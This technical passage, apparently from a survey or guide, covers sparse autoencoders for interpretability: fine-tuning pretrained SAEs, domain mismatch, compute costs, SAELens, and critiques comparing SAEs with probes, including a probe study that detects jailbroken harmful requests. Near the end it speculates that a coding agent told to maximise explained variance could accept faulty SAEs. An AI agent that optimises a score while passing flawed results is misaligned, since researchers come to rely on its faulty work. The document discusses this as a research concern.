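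Even when the reconstruction is good, the fine-tuned model may use the latents differently. Galichin and colleagues looked for the latents in Gemma-2-2B that responded more to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Only five of the top 64 in the base model were also in the top 64 in the chat model. A user should therefore search for relevant latents in the model under study, even if the labels come from its base version.

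Some projects deliberately keep the old SAE. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and used the unchanged Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to find which latents the training had affected. Retraining the SAEs would have made it hard to separate changes in the model from changes in the SAEs. The comparison can still miss changes that the old latents don't capture, so the reconstruction error needs checking too.

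If a pretrained SAE is not good enough, a short fine-tune may fix it. Kissane and colleagues continued training their Mistral base SAE on 5 million activations from the chat model. Their results include the activations with unusually large norms.

| SAE used on the Mistral-7B chat model | Chat-model tokens in training | L0 | Explained variance | Delta LM loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, unchanged | 0 | 170 | 32.2% | 0.14 |
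| Base SAE, fine-tuned | 5M | 86 | 65.4% | 0.11 |
| New SAE | 800M | 101 | 69.4% | 0.08 |

The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed slightly less well than the new one, but it also used fewer latents per token. By the operation counts from earlier sections, training the new SAE would take about 24 hours on an A100 and cost $32, while fine-tuning would take nine minutes and cost 20 cents. The actual time saving is probably less than 160-fold, because the fine-tune used batches one sixteenth the size, so it took only ten times fewer steps. Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuned latents were as interpretable as the new ones.

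Google DeepMind used the same approach for all the chat models in Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections of conversations, generated replies with the Gemma models, and fine-tuned the base SAEs on the resulting conversations. They say this sped up training and made each chat SAE easier to compare with its base version, but they don't report how much faster training was.

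### Fine-tuning an SAE to preserve predictions

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct a language model's activations, but some projects need the model to make the same predictions when the reconstructions replace the original activations. End-to-end training encourages this by adding to the loss the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions with the reconstructions.

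Each step of end-to-end training needs two forward passes through the whole language model and one backward pass, which together take about four times as much compute as a single forward pass. End-to-end training also can't stop the forward pass at the SAE's layer, shuffle the activations, or share them between SAEs. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that for six SAEs at a middle layer, the compute spent on the language model could increase up to 48 times.

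Karvonen's cheaper version uses the end-to-end loss only for the last 25 million tokens of a 500-million-token run:

L = ½(‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

The program sets α for each batch so that both terms are equally large. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.5, α is 400. This avoids tuning another setting, which would be difficult because the ratio between the terms varied from 50 to 1,000 across models and layers.

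This short fine-tune reduced delta LM loss by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token and took about half the time, but it did worse with 20.

For a 16,384-latent SAE on Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary training step takes 2.48 billion operations per token, and an end-to-end step takes about 21 billion by Karvonen's factor of four. Training end-to-end on only the last 25 million tokens, 5% of the run, therefore adds nearly 40% to the total compute. Doing so throughout would multiply the total by more than eight.

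The method also works on finished SAEs, including downloaded ones. Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from the SAEBench collection for 15 million tokens, with mixed results on practical tests. L1 SAEs became better at detecting concepts and at changing one fact without disturbing others, but worse on the professions test, which Chanin later found unreliable. TopK SAEs changed less and did not consistently improve or get worse. Fine-tuning therefore makes the most sense for circuit analysis, where reconstruction errors can hide important steps.

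The error that fine-tuning removes seems to be simple. In one experiment, Karvonen trained only a small correction to the SAE's weights, with less than 0.1% as many parameters as the SAE, and got more than half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. McDougall and colleagues used a variant of the full method on a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

### When the text is different

An SAE learns latents for what is common in its training text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, one with web text and one with conversations. Each explained about 81% of the variance on its own kind of text and 74–75% on the other.

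The difference was larger for the direction in activation space that separates requests the model refuses from harmless ones. A single latent from the conversation SAE matched this direction about as well as 32 latents from the web SAE. An SAE trained on the base model with conversations also captured it better than one trained on the chat model with web text. For a project about chat behaviour, the training text may therefore matter more than the choice between the base and chat model.

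A user can't always predict a mismatch from the subject or language. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested an SAE they had trained on Qwen-2.5-7B with educational web pages, and another from Llama Scope. On ordinary web text, the first explained 71.9% of the variance and the second 67.2%. On Russian text, the first did much worse, but the second did about as well as before.

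| Text | Qwen SAE | Qwen SAE with 1,024 added latents | Llama Scope SAE | Llama Scope SAE with 1,024 added latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 75.6% |

The added latents come from SAE Boost, which freezes the original SAE and trains a small second one to predict the original's reconstruction error on the new text. Adding the two outputs gives the improved reconstruction. Only about five more latents fired per token, and results on ordinary text changed by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole Qwen SAE on UN debates raised explained variance on the debates even further, to 85.0%, but lowered it on ordinary text from 71.9% to 51.5%.

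SAE Boost leaves the existing latents and their labels unchanged, but it saves little compute. Each small SAE was trained on a billion tokens, and the language model had to process all of them. Processing a token with Qwen-2.5-7B takes about 11 billion operations, while training 1,024 latents on it takes only 44 million.

Training a new SAE can be cheaper for a narrow subject and a small model. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on 49 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same width, although Gemma Scope's training runs were at least 80 times as long. At the speed of Chanin's shorter runs on Gemma-2-2B, training on that many tokens would take half an hour on an H100 and cost less than $1.50. Part of the improvement may come from the uniform layout of the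 examples, so the advantage could be smaller on hospital notes or research papers.

A quick way to test a pretrained SAE on another language is to look for latents specific to that language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched published SAEs using only 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of 15 languages. They looked for latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language. They found 540 among about two million latents for Llama 3.2 1B. The search would take a few minutes on an A100. However, a latent that fires on Turkish doesn't show that the SAE has captured what Turkish texts are about, so the user should also measure the reconstruction error.

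### When the concept has no latent

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a latent for every concept. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

To test for a missing latent, a user can collect a few hundred examples with and without the concept, train a probe on the raw activations, and compare how well the probe and the best single latent separate the examples. If the probe works and the latent doesn't, the model represents the concept but the SAE lacks a clean latent for it. If neither works, a different layer may be a better choice. Probes are a high standard for latents to meet. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested both on detecting Gemma 2's ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and the probes beat the SAE latents on the kinds of questions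 the probes had trained on.

A latent that passes this test may still respond only to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) raises this concern about latents that fire on reasoning text. Putting the same words into unrelated sentences is an easy check.

The SAE's width or L0 may also be the problem, which a user can test by running the same examples through other SAEs for that layer. A narrower SAE may help if a more specific latent has absorbed some of the clear cases, and a wider one may help if no latent comes close to matching the concept. Gemma Scope 2 has residual stream SAEs at four widths, with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150, for four layers of each Gemma 3 model.

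A latent can also be missing by chance, because SAEs trained with different seeds learn different latents, as Paulo and Belrose found. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained with extra seeds for one combination of width and L0 at the same four layers, so a user can look for the concept in those before training a new SAE.

### When there is no SAE for the layer or model

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a user can try the SAE from the nearest available layer and measure the delta LM loss. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this similarity in *Group-SAE* to train one SAE for several layers.

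The method compares the directions of residual stream activations at different layers and repeatedly merges the most similar groups of layers. It uses the fewest groups that keep the largest angular distance within each group, averaged over all groups, below 0.2. Each group's SAE is trained on activations from randomly chosen layers in that group. If running the language model takes compute A and training one SAE takes compute T, covering L layers with G groups reduces the total from A + LT to A + GT.

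Ghilardi and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 12, 24 and 16 layers, and the method divided the layers into 6, 9 and 6 groups. Total compute fell by 42.5%, 53.3% and 53.7%. Unexplained variance rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and the increase in the language model's loss was about 0.6 percentage points larger. Automated interpretability scores hardly changed. Grouped SAEs also reconstructed activations better than smaller SAEs trained separately on every layer with the same compute. The largest model had only a billion parameters, and the method saves nothing for someone who needs an SAE for a single layer.

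If nobody has trained an SAE for the model, one from a smaller model may be a good starting point. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map between the residual streams of two models and used it to convert the SAE's weights. Starting from the converted SAE reduced the compute needed to train one on the larger model by up to 50%.

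McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer models from already trained SAEs in a similar way. Because they had used Matryoshka training, the most general latents came first in each SAE. They took the first latents from the earliest layer and, for each one, marked the most similar latent in each later layer as a duplicate. They then took the first unmarked latents from the next layer.

The combined model starts with too many active latents. If each of four layers averages 40 active latents per token, the total is 160. McDougall and colleagues therefore began with a high target L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps. Many of the crosscoder's latents still pointed in roughly their original directions at the end, which suggests the single-layer SAEs were a good starting point. They don't say how much training time starting from these SAEs saved.

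### A new suite for Qwen3.8-27B

The code suite for Qwen3.8-27B needed new SAEs because Alibaba's Qwen-Scope does not cover that model and the suite's maker wanted latents that were useful for code. The maker's goal was to speed up the model with a small draft model, which predicts several tokens ahead for the large model to accept or reject. The SAEs help choose which information from the large model's activations the draft model receives.

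Qwen3.8 itself wrote part of the 110 million tokens of training code. The previous section's cost estimate assumes that all 64 TopK SAEs shared each pass through the language model. In that case, the compute was

N(2P + 64 × 12dM)

where N is the number of tokens and P the number of parameters in the language model. With P = 27 billion, d = 5,120 and M = 40,960, running the model takes 54 billion operations per token and training the SAEs takes 161 billion. The total is 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which gives the earlier figure of 53 hours and $70 for an A100 at 40% of its maximum speed. This excludes writing the code samples, scoring the latents and any failed runs.

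Training all the SAEs together would need at least seven 80 GB GPUs, because their weights, gradients and Adam averages take up 430 GB. Training them one at a time needs much less memory, but running the language model separately for each would take about 470 hours and cost $630. Saving the activations instead would take 72 TB of storage, which costs about $57 a day on S3. Grouping layers in the same proportion as in the 24-layer Pythia model would leave 24 SAEs to train and save only about $33 on the shared run.

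The SAEs left 6–23% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. Hiding the 1,000 most code-specific latents from the draft model reduced the acceptance of its predictions by 18.3%, while hiding random latents had almost no effect. The SAEs did worse on the model's written reasoning after further training on code. Using reconstructed activations there lowered what appears to be the same acceptance measure by 8.5% with SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, and by 16% after another 60 million tokens of code.

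## How SAELens and its registry changed newcomers' projects

SAELens began as a tool for training SAEs, but by 2025 its developers expected most people to use it to load SAEs that others had trained. Over the same period, newcomers to interpretability gained hundreds of published SAEs to study. It is harder to establish whether the library changed their projects, and whether any change was good.

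### From research code to a shared library

Joseph Bloom wrote the original SAELens code during MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He released it in February 2024 with the SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and called the codebase "pretty crazy right now" in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. The first packaged version came out on 6 April 2024, according to the release list on piwheels' *sae-lens* page, and versions 1, 2 and 3 followed by the end of May. A new major version usually breaks some existing code, so anyone who started a project that spring was building on an unstable library.

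SAELens' early package description, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, says the codebase would be valuable mainly for making SAEs easy to train for people with little expertise. To load a pretrained SAE, users had to assemble a long file name from the layer, place and width, download the file, and pass it to a separate loader. The registry later replaced these steps with two short names, and it covers SAEs from many teams as well as Bloom's own.

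Version 6 followed on 14 July 2025. The SAELens migration guide explains that the developers removed many training options because new users found them confusing and daunting. They also separated the SAE code from the code that runs language models, so people could train SAEs on other networks, such as vision models. The guide covers loading SAEs first because the developers expected this to matter to most users, though it gives no usage figures.

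SAELens and Neuronpedia now belong to the same organisation, Decode. Neuronpedia lists David Chanin as the active developer of SAELens, the most popular tool for SAEs. Chanin is also the lead author of the papers on feature hedging and on wrongly chosen L0 values, which document many of the faults of SAEs.

### What the defaults decide

A beginner who follows the examples accepts many choices without making them. These choices have changed a lot since 2024.

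| Setting | Example in the early package | Example in the current guide |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 Small | A one-layer model trained on simple stories |
| Place | Residual stream | MLP output |
| Design | L1 | L1 |
| Latents | 49,152 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 300 million | 123 million |
| Batch size | 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.00005 |
| L1 coefficient | 0.00008 | 5 |
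| Starting value of the decoder bias | Geometric median of the activations | Zero |

Based on the operation counts from earlier sections, an A100 at 40% of its maximum speed would finish the current example in about four minutes, for less than ten cents. The example teaches the steps of training, but it uses the L1 design, which the same SAELens guide labels as legacy. Someone who copies the example and changes only the language model will therefore train a kind of SAE that the developers no longer recommend.

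The L1 coefficients in the table differ by a factor of more than 60,000, partly because the two versions scale the activations and the loss differently. The developers warn that the defaults "may not be optimal for real SAEs" and suggest copying the settings of a published SAE instead. They link to an L1 SAE that Bloom trained for the first Gemma 2B. But a coefficient copied from an old settings file could be far too weak in the current version, leaving L0 very high.

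For TopK and BatchTopK, the default is 100 active latents per token. That is in the middle of the range Karvonen and colleagues suggested, but half of what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favoured for Gemma-2-2B. The default is the same for every layer of every model. In Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small, the average number of active latents (L0) rose from 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth, so a beginner who keeps the default for that model will get many more active latents than Bloom did.

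SAELens version 6 raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 and the starting threshold from 0.001 to 0.01. The library's JumpReLU examples scale activations to an average length of √d, which on Gemma-2-2B makes every value 48 times as large as in Google DeepMind's original recipe. A bandwidth of 0.05 at that scale is equivalent to 0.00104 in the original recipe, almost exactly what Google DeepMind used. The old default was 48 times too narrow. But the current guide's example for the original loss sets the bandwidth to 0.01, a fifth of the default, and a beginner who copies it may find that L0 hardly falls.

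SAELens version 6 always starts the decoder bias at zero, whereas the early package started it at the centre of the activations. Removing the option made the library simpler for most beginners but riskier for anyone studying protein models, where Simon and colleagues needed centring to avoid many dead latents.

### Other training libraries

Two other libraries cover needs that SAELens serves less well. The first, dictionary_learning, is a small codebase for people who want to modify the training method. Karvonen, who helps maintain it, says a new SAE design fits in one file of about 350 lines. The library includes eight tested designs, with BatchTopK as the recommended default, and reproducible baselines for SAEBench. It has fewer features than SAELens and can't spread training over several GPUs.

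EleutherAI's Sparsify, which only streams activations, is better suited to large language models because it supports multiple GPUs and has special GPU code for sparse decoding.

People can move SAEs between libraries, but someone has to write the conversion code. SAELens invites users to contribute their custom loaders so that others don't have to write their own.

### The argument for a large effect

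The claim that SAELens changed newcomers' projects combines four smaller claims:

1. Training an SAE used to be a real obstacle for newcomers.
2. Default settings and the registry made the obstacle smaller.
3. Newcomers then chose projects that suited the available SAEs.
4. The field benefited.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### Was training an obstacle?

Money was a small part of the problem, at least for small language models. Bloom's slow runs on GPT-2 Small each took 20 hours and cost about $10. The improved runs took three hours, or $1.50 at the same hourly price, and Karvonen later estimated about 20 cents per SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Thirty failed three-hour runs would cost $45, but they would take almost four days if run one after another, and the researcher would have to work out what went wrong each time.

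Bloom's release shows how hard that can be. The code used ghost gradients, which train dead latents to predict what the rest of the SAE missed, as the AuxK loss does. This method replaces a dead latent's ReLU with an exponential function, which has a slope even for negative inputs. Bloom's code mistakenly applied ReLU first, which turned a dead latent's negative input into zero. The exponential then always output one, so the encoder received no gradient.

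The SAEs were still fairly good, so the results did not reveal the mistake. Bloom had credited the improvement to ghost gradients, but had cut the number of latents from about 50,000 to 25,000 at the same time, which also reduces dead latents. Someone else noticed the error within a day of publication.

Measuring the SAEs was difficult too. A commenter tested two of them with different code and found a similar L0 but a much larger increase in the language model's loss than Bloom had. When Bloom tested the commenter's SAEs, they seemed to perform very badly until Bloom corrected for a difference in how the two programs handled the decoder bias. Bloom had also calculated explained variance without subtracting the mean, but fixing this hardly changed the results. A newcomer working alone could have spent days on any of these problems.

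Some sparse autoencoder designs are harder to train than others. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* suggests that few practitioners use JumpReLU because the original version is so hard to train.

Some individuals now train whole sets of SAEs. *qwen3 0.6b SAE* trained one for every layer of a small Qwen model in about three hours on a single rented GPU. Renaming the online repository near the end of the run caused a restart, and a flaw in the restart left layer 17 with a worse SAE than the others. Although the compute was cheap, the run still needed someone who could recognise a bad layer.

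For large models and wide SAEs, money remains an obstacle. No newcomer could have paid to train Gemma Scope, and a team at Google DeepMind has called the initial cost of training SAEs "major". For small models, training was an obstacle mostly because of the skill and time it required.

### Did the library make it smaller?

Good defaults address some of these problems. BatchTopK removes the search for an L1 coefficient, and the current version of SAELens has no ghost gradients to get wrong. The registry stores an SAE's settings with its weights, so two people who load the same SAE should run the same calculation. This would have prevented much of the confusion over Bloom's results.

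SAELens accounts for only part of this change, because other people were making SAEs easier to use at the same time. Anyone could download Bloom's weights from Hugging Face before SAELens was a package. Soon after Bloom released the weights, Neuronpedia's developer generated example texts for more than 3,000 latents in each layer and put them online for people to browse without writing code. The registry's usefulness also depended on the SAEs in it, most of which came from teams with far more compute than Bloom.

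### What newcomers worked on

Course material shows a shift towards loading pretrained SAEs. ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, at first had students train SAEs on toy models. Callum McDougall greatly expanded the exercises in October 2024. In the new version, *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders Colab*, by far the longest section introduces SAELens and Neuronpedia and has students load SAEs, rebuild parts of a dashboard and search for latents. The next section covers circuits, and training comes last.

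Of SAELens' five tutorials, two use existing SAEs, one trains an SAE on a language model, and two use artificial data.

Among fellowship projects, the shift from training SAEs to loading them was less clear. Bloom trained SAEs during MATS in the winter of 2023–24 because few were available. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, a MATS project from the same winter, also involved training SAEs for that reason. A year later, two MATS researchers led a study that used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to test SAEs on 113 classification tasks. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's MATS project on L0 still required training many new SAEs, because the published ones covered too few L0 values to study its effect properly.

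Published SAEs also encouraged small projects from the start. Bloom's post suggested three that required no SAE training, for people who wanted to learn: finding latents that fire together, finding latents that repeat across layers, and finding dashboards that give a misleading impression. In December 2024, *Compositionality and Ambiguity: Latent Co-occurrence and Interpretable Subspaces* linked to Bloom's release and studied latents that fire together. Other posts that linked to the release proposed new training methods, so it also helped people who wanted to train SAEs.

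The models that people studied also changed. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists five SAE releases between February and July 2024, then none until November 2026. Google DeepMind released its Gemma Scope suite in July 2024, the month the gap began. Later papers often use that suite, including *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which studies latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

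This timing fits the idea that researchers work where good SAEs are available, but it doesn't show that SAELens caused the move, because the library, Neuronpedia and Gemma Scope all appeared within a few months of one another, while researchers were also turning to larger language models.

The same people also worked on several of these developments. Neel Nanda mentored Bloom's project, helped to create Gemma Scope and was senior author on the study with 113 tasks. McDougall wrote the ARENA exercises and later led the paper on Gemma Scope 2. Fellows who worked with Nanda would probably have used Gemma Scope even without a registry. A better test would count beginners' projects on two similar language models before and after a suite was released for only one of them.

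### Which projects need which route

Some projects are possible only with one of the two routes, whatever a newcomer prefers.

| Project | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a model by changing a latent | Load | One SAE with a suitable latent is enough |
| Case study of one latent or a family of latents | Load | Published labels and example texts give a starting point |
| Tracing circuits | Load | Needs matching transcoders or SAEs at many layers, which are expensive to train |
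| Auditing a model or dataset for hidden problems | Load | Many latents are available to search, though a fine-tuned model may need a fine-tuned SAE |
| Comparing SAEs with simpler methods | Load | The simpler methods are usually cheap to train |
| Testing a new design or loss | Train | No published SAE uses it yet |
| Studying seeds, dead latents or training length | Train | Needs many SAEs that differ in only one setting |
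| Studying a new language model | Train | No suite exists, though an SAE from a related model may help |

The registry matters most for circuit analysis, which can require a transcoder for every layer of a model. A beginner is unlikely to train a good one for each layer, whereas someone who wants a single SAE for steering can train it in an afternoon.

Comparisons with other methods can still require some training. If the control is an SAE, for example one with random directions, the researcher has to train it on the same activations as the SAE under test. Projects on newer models can also borrow from earlier work. For example, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80* is an SAE for one layer of Qwen3-8B, trained on about 100 million tokens with the dictionary_learning library, following a recipe that matched Karvonen's.

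### A few models receive most of the attention

Shared SAEs let researchers check one another's results on the same latents. Bloom chose GPT-2 Small for this reason. The interpretability community already knew the model well, even though it was not impressive.

The drawback is that findings may not apply to other models. SAEBench's main results come from Gemma-2-2B, and three of the best-known critical studies of SAEs also rely mainly on Gemma 2 models. If SAEs work unusually well or badly on that family, both supporters and critics could draw the wrong conclusions. Results do vary between families. In tests by Galichin and colleagues, SAEs for Qwen2.5 worked better on conversations than those for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.

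Neuronpedia's recent posts suggest that its range of tools and methods is widening. In June 2026, it announced a tool for exploring more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models. It has also added several methods that compete with or complement SAEs.

### Simple probes often do better

A larger objection is that newcomers may have learned to use a tool that doesn't work very well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help with probing on 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences.

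For each task, the team took the SAE's latents at the last token, kept the 16 or 128 whose average values differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them. The alternatives were five standard methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

The team imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data, then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final test score. This was fairer than comparing the best of many SAE probes with a single baseline, since one of the probes could win by luck. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

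SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement when the team trained them on as few as two examples, on very unequal classes, or with up to half the labels flipped at random. SAEs might have been more useful in these conditions because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less affected by poor data than one that uses thousands of raw numbers.

They also generalised worse to changed text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after the team translated the text into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

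Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that weak baselines could explain the small advantage Anthropic researchers had earlier reported for SAE probes. SAE probes limited to the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use the strongest response anywhere in the text, but the baselines still saw only the last token. After the team added a baseline that could also draw on the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

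SAEs did help the team find mistakes in the datasets. One latent fired on ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as correct, and it was more accurate than logistic regression on such mislabelled examples. But logistic regression could also find many of the errors. The remaining advantage of SAEs was partly practical, because Neuronpedia already had tools to show what a latent responds to.

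Kantamneni and colleagues don't generalize their results to all uses of SAEs. Researchers need an SAE least when they already know the concept and have labelled examples, as they do in probing.

### Google DeepMind changes direction

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give less priority to research on improving SAEs. The decision drew attention because the team had made Gemma Scope and several of its members had helped design JumpReLU.

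In their own experiment, they tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with different jailbreaks. The test included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to put harmful text into capital letters.

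An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on new prompts. Fitting the training data took about 20 latents, and they did clearly worse on the new prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE seems to have discarded useful information.

Smith and colleagues also based their decision on other evidence, including other teams' failures to beat simple methods at steering models and removing knowledge from them. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. The evidence on steering remains disputed. *AxBench* found that even simple baselines did better than SAEs, but a reply's title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines".

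Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the probing experiment could not show what was wrong with SAEs. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers than an ordinary probe, because harmful intent may depend on many concepts. If it does, the result would count against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs.

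Marks would rather test SAEs on problems where no labelled data can isolate the unwanted behaviour. For example, every training example for a profession classifier might mix profession with gender. A person could then decide which latents to switch off by reading their labels. Marks concedes that the best-known demonstration of this became less impressive when others found that deleting gendered words also works well.

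One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap still mattered. Coming close to the linear probe would have been acceptable, but falling far behind suggested that the SAE had missed the concept or that the concept was not natural for the model. Both sides agreed that SAEs could help people find hypotheses to test. They disagreed more about how much of the field's effort this deserved.

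The team did not abandon SAEs, and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Around the same time, Nanda (2025) argued in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers should choose methods by how well they perform on concrete safety problems. This makes it important for newcomers to include a simple baseline in any project that uses an SAE.

These negative results also support part of the case for shared SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues could test two large language models without training an SAE for either. If critics had needed to train good SAEs first, researchers might have taken longer to learn how strong simple probes are, and supporters of SAEs could more easily have blamed the negative results on how the critics trained theirs.

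### Random baselines

If standard tests can't distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one, a newcomer who loads an SAE with good scores and studies its latents may learn little about the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) investigated this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

They first created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, of which 20 were active on average, and trained SAEs on them with the correct width and L0. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only three features.

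Features may be harder to recover in this test than in a real language model because they overlap more. Twenty features are active in 100 dimensions, or 20%, while an L0 of 160 in Gemma-2-2B is only 7% of the dimensions. However, the test's features occur independently of one another, which makes recovery easier. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would make it even harder.

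In the second experiment, the team used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to compare fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. One froze the decoder at its random starting values, so the latents' directions could not change. Another froze the encoder weights, so training adjusted only the thresholds and the decoder. The mildest version let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or higher.

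| SAE | Explained variance, JumpReLU | Detecting a concept with one latent, BatchTopK | Changing one fact without disturbing others, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | – | Up to 0.78 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the version whose decoder stayed near its initial values. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

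The version with the most freedom to learn gives the strongest results. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, turning a random direction that far towards a particular feature would raise its cosine similarity with that feature from about 0.02 to 0.6, so these latents could still learn a good deal. In the two versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder was also free to learn when each latent should fire, which is what the interpretability and detection scores mostly measure.

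Fully freezing either half considerably damaged reconstruction and fact editing, so those tests do detect some learning. Detecting a concept with one latent is much less informative, because with over 73,000 latents to choose from, one may match the concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that their work criticizes how researchers evaluate SAEs and is not a verdict against SAEs themselves. Chanin reached a similar conclusion about two of the SAEBench scores by other means.

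Adding a random baseline to a project takes one more training run. Each of these SAEs needed about 12 hours on an A100, or about $16 at $1.35 an hour. A full comparison of three designs at five values of L0, with an unrestricted version and all three restricted versions of each, would take 60 SAEs and cost almost $1,000 for one layer. A newcomer who has loaded one SAE could still afford to train a single control for it, as long as the original training data and settings are public.

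### Coding agents and the cost of engineering

If skill and time were the main obstacles to training small SAEs, AI coding agents should reduce them. Agents can write the data pipeline, convert an SAE from another format, start a sweep and restart failed runs. Orchestra Research has packaged SAELens instructions for Hermes Agent, a coding agent from Nous Research. The package requires SAELens version 6 or later, a useful precaution because an agent that has learned from older examples might otherwise write outdated code.

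Agents probably help more with training SAEs than with loading them. Loading an SAE from the registry already takes one command, so an agent can save little time there, but building and debugging a training run can take days. As that work becomes quicker, newcomers have less reason to choose a language model merely because someone has published SAEs for it, and their projects could become less concentrated on a few models.

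Agents don't make wide SAEs cheaper to train, and they may not recognise a bad one. Bloom's faulty ghost gradients produced SAEs with good statistics, and an agent told to maximise explained variance could have accepted those SAEs. An agent could also choose an L0 that is too high, or spend a sweep improving a score that a partly random SAE can match. Packaged instructions can't show how often agents make these mistakes. A direct test would give newcomers the same SAE project with and without an agent, then compare how long they took and how many faults an expert found in their results.
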